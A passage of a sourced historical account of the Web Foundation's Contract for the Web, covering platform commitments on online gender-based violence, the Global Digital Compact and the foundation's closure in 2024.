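The Lab produced the effort's most concrete result. *Towards Trusted Design* (Dean, Dunford and colleagues, 2022) calls the Lab the Contract's "flagship initiative". Its first project dealt with the abuse of women online and followed consultations the foundation had begun in 2020. In the workshops, 120 experts from more than 35 countries produced 11 prototype tools, designed around five semi-fictional women in public life.

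On 1 July 2021, Facebook, Google, TikTok and Twitter announced commitments at a United Nations forum on gender equality in Paris. According to the Web Foundation's *Facebook, Google, TikTok and Twitter make unprecedented commitments to tackle the abuse* (2021), they promised women more control over who could see, share or reply to their posts, and better ways to report abuse and track their reports. The companies would also publish data on their progress, and the foundation would report on it every year.

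Quartz noted that the companies' promises did not commit them to any particular prototype. The foundation said they would act within "a set and clear time frame", but on the day of the announcement only TikTok said when it would begin testing, as Sharpe told Marketplace.

Web Foundation's *Progress by social media platforms* (2022) reviewed the results in September 2022, mostly on the basis of the companies' own announcements.

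| Company | Control over posts and contact | Reporting abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | A mode that blocks abusive accounts for seven days; posts limited to a chosen circle of up to 150 people; a way to leave unwanted conversations | A new process that asks users what happened and leaves Twitter to work out which rule applies |
| Meta (formerly Facebook) | On Instagram, filters for offensive message requests, limits on comments from strangers and a setting for sensitive content | "More prominent" reporting on Messenger |
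| TikTok | Tests of safety reminders and of a "dislike" button for comments | Clearer guidance, but no announced change to the process |
| Google | No new steps announced for YouTube | No new steps announced for YouTube; a separate unit released a tool for documenting and managing harassment, developed with Twitter |

The foundation judged that Twitter had made "substantial progress" and the other three much less. Twitter said that its new process had increased actionable reports by 50% during testing. The only measure of harm that appeared independent concerned a feature outside the commitments, a prompt asking users to reconsider an offensive post. In peer-reviewed research on 200,000 tweets, the prompt reduced offensive tweets by 6%.

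Nobody could tell whether women suffered less abuse as a result of the commitments, because the companies had not supplied enough of the "meaningful data" they had promised. In *A web for everyone*, Katherine Townsend (2022), the foundation's interim policy director, wrote that the work was still falling short on transparency about both the scale of abuse and the effect of the changes. She also reported a complaint from civil society groups that the tools were used after the harassment and required victims to learn a new reporting system.

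The foundation then moved towards its critics' position. Its report *Strengthening Accountability for Online Gender-Based Violence* (2022) drew on interviews and workshops with more than 70 people and concluded that the field needed a global accountability mechanism. The foundation's *Building Blocks for OGBV Accountability* (2022) lists regulation and enforcement among six requirements, because regulators can place clearer duties on technology companies. The experience with the four companies suggests that voluntary promises can produce new features, at least at a willing company, but can't make a company disclose whether those features work.

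The Lab's second project, in 2022, dealt with deceptive design, meaning interfaces that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Under a related clause of the Contract, companies support research into how design affects privacy. Simply Secure, a project partner, reported that 117 people from 31 countries took part and that the project produced "five opportunities" for change. These were proposals, and Simply Secure's announcement mentions no company commitments.

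### The Global Digital Compact

Nwakanma meanwhile worked on digital policy at the United Nations. In 2020 she spoke at the launch of its Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which followed up the panel report that had underwhelmed her. The United Nations then began planning a Global Digital Compact, an agreement on common principles for digital technology. She discussed the compact in an undated interview with Missions Publiques, an organisation that runs citizens' dialogues. The interview probably took place in 2022, since it refers to the war in Ukraine and to a summit then planned for 2023.

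"This Global Digital Compact is a universal format of the contract for the web," Nwakanma said, and as Chief Web Advocate she would bring to it what the foundation had learned. Her main demand was that everyone the Compact affected should have a say. She told a story about a development worker who gave an African village a washing machine to spare the women their walk to the river. The village had no electricity or running water, and the women valued the walk as a time to talk and learn from each other. She also wanted a gender perspective throughout the Compact, because women were less likely than men to be online.

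The comparison is largely accurate on subject matter. The Contract already covered most of the seven priorities she listed for the Compact, including universal connection, data protection, human rights online and disinformation. The main addition was artificial intelligence, which the Contract addresses only through a right to object to automated decisions.

The two agreements differ more in who made them. Companies and campaigners helped write the Contract and could endorse it on the same terms as governments. Companies and campaigners could also contribute to the Compact, but only states could adopt it. The United Nations General Assembly did so on 22 September 2024, as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Compact therefore has the broad government backing that the Contract lacked, but it is not a treaty and no court can enforce it. The foundation had hoped to embed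 the Contract's principles in United Nations forums. The Compact partly achieved this, though the overlap alone doesn't show that the Contract influenced its wording.

### The end of the foundation

Five days later, in a letter dated 27 September, the foundation announced that it would close at the end of the month (Web Foundation, 2024). Berners-Lee and his co-founder Rosemary Leith wrote that nearly 70% of the world was online, up from just over 20% in 2009, and that many other organisations now defended users' rights. They saw social media companies' trade in personal data and concentration of power as the greatest threat. Berners-Lee would focus on the Solid Protocol, which is meant to give people control over their own data.

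The letter links to the Contract's website but doesn't assess the Contract or name a successor to run it. The closure left the Contract without the organisation that was supposed to track progress and remove endorsers who fell short. It also came before the 2025 deadlines for mobile data prices and digital skills, and before the halfway mark for broadband.

No known systematic assessment from 2025 or 2026 examines whether endorsers kept their promises. Berners-Lee gave the Contract a chapter of his 2025 memoir, which SpeedReaders' review of the book, *This Is for Everyone*, called a "clarion call" and took as a sign of how unhappy he was with the state of the web. Dowbor (2026) reviewed the same book in *This is for everyone* and presented the Contract and Solid as two responses to the power of a few corporations, but did not judge what the Contract had achieved.

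Berners-Lee has put his hopes in Solid. In a New Yorker profile, reposted by Portside as *Tim Berners-Lee Invented the World Wide Web*, he said of building alternatives to Facebook and Instagram, "And we don't need to ask for permission." In 2019 he had wanted those companies to take part in the Contract. Thomas Hatch, co-founder of the software company SaltStack, recommended a technical approach at the time, telling SecurityWeek that goodwill might work at first but "will likely wear out over time".
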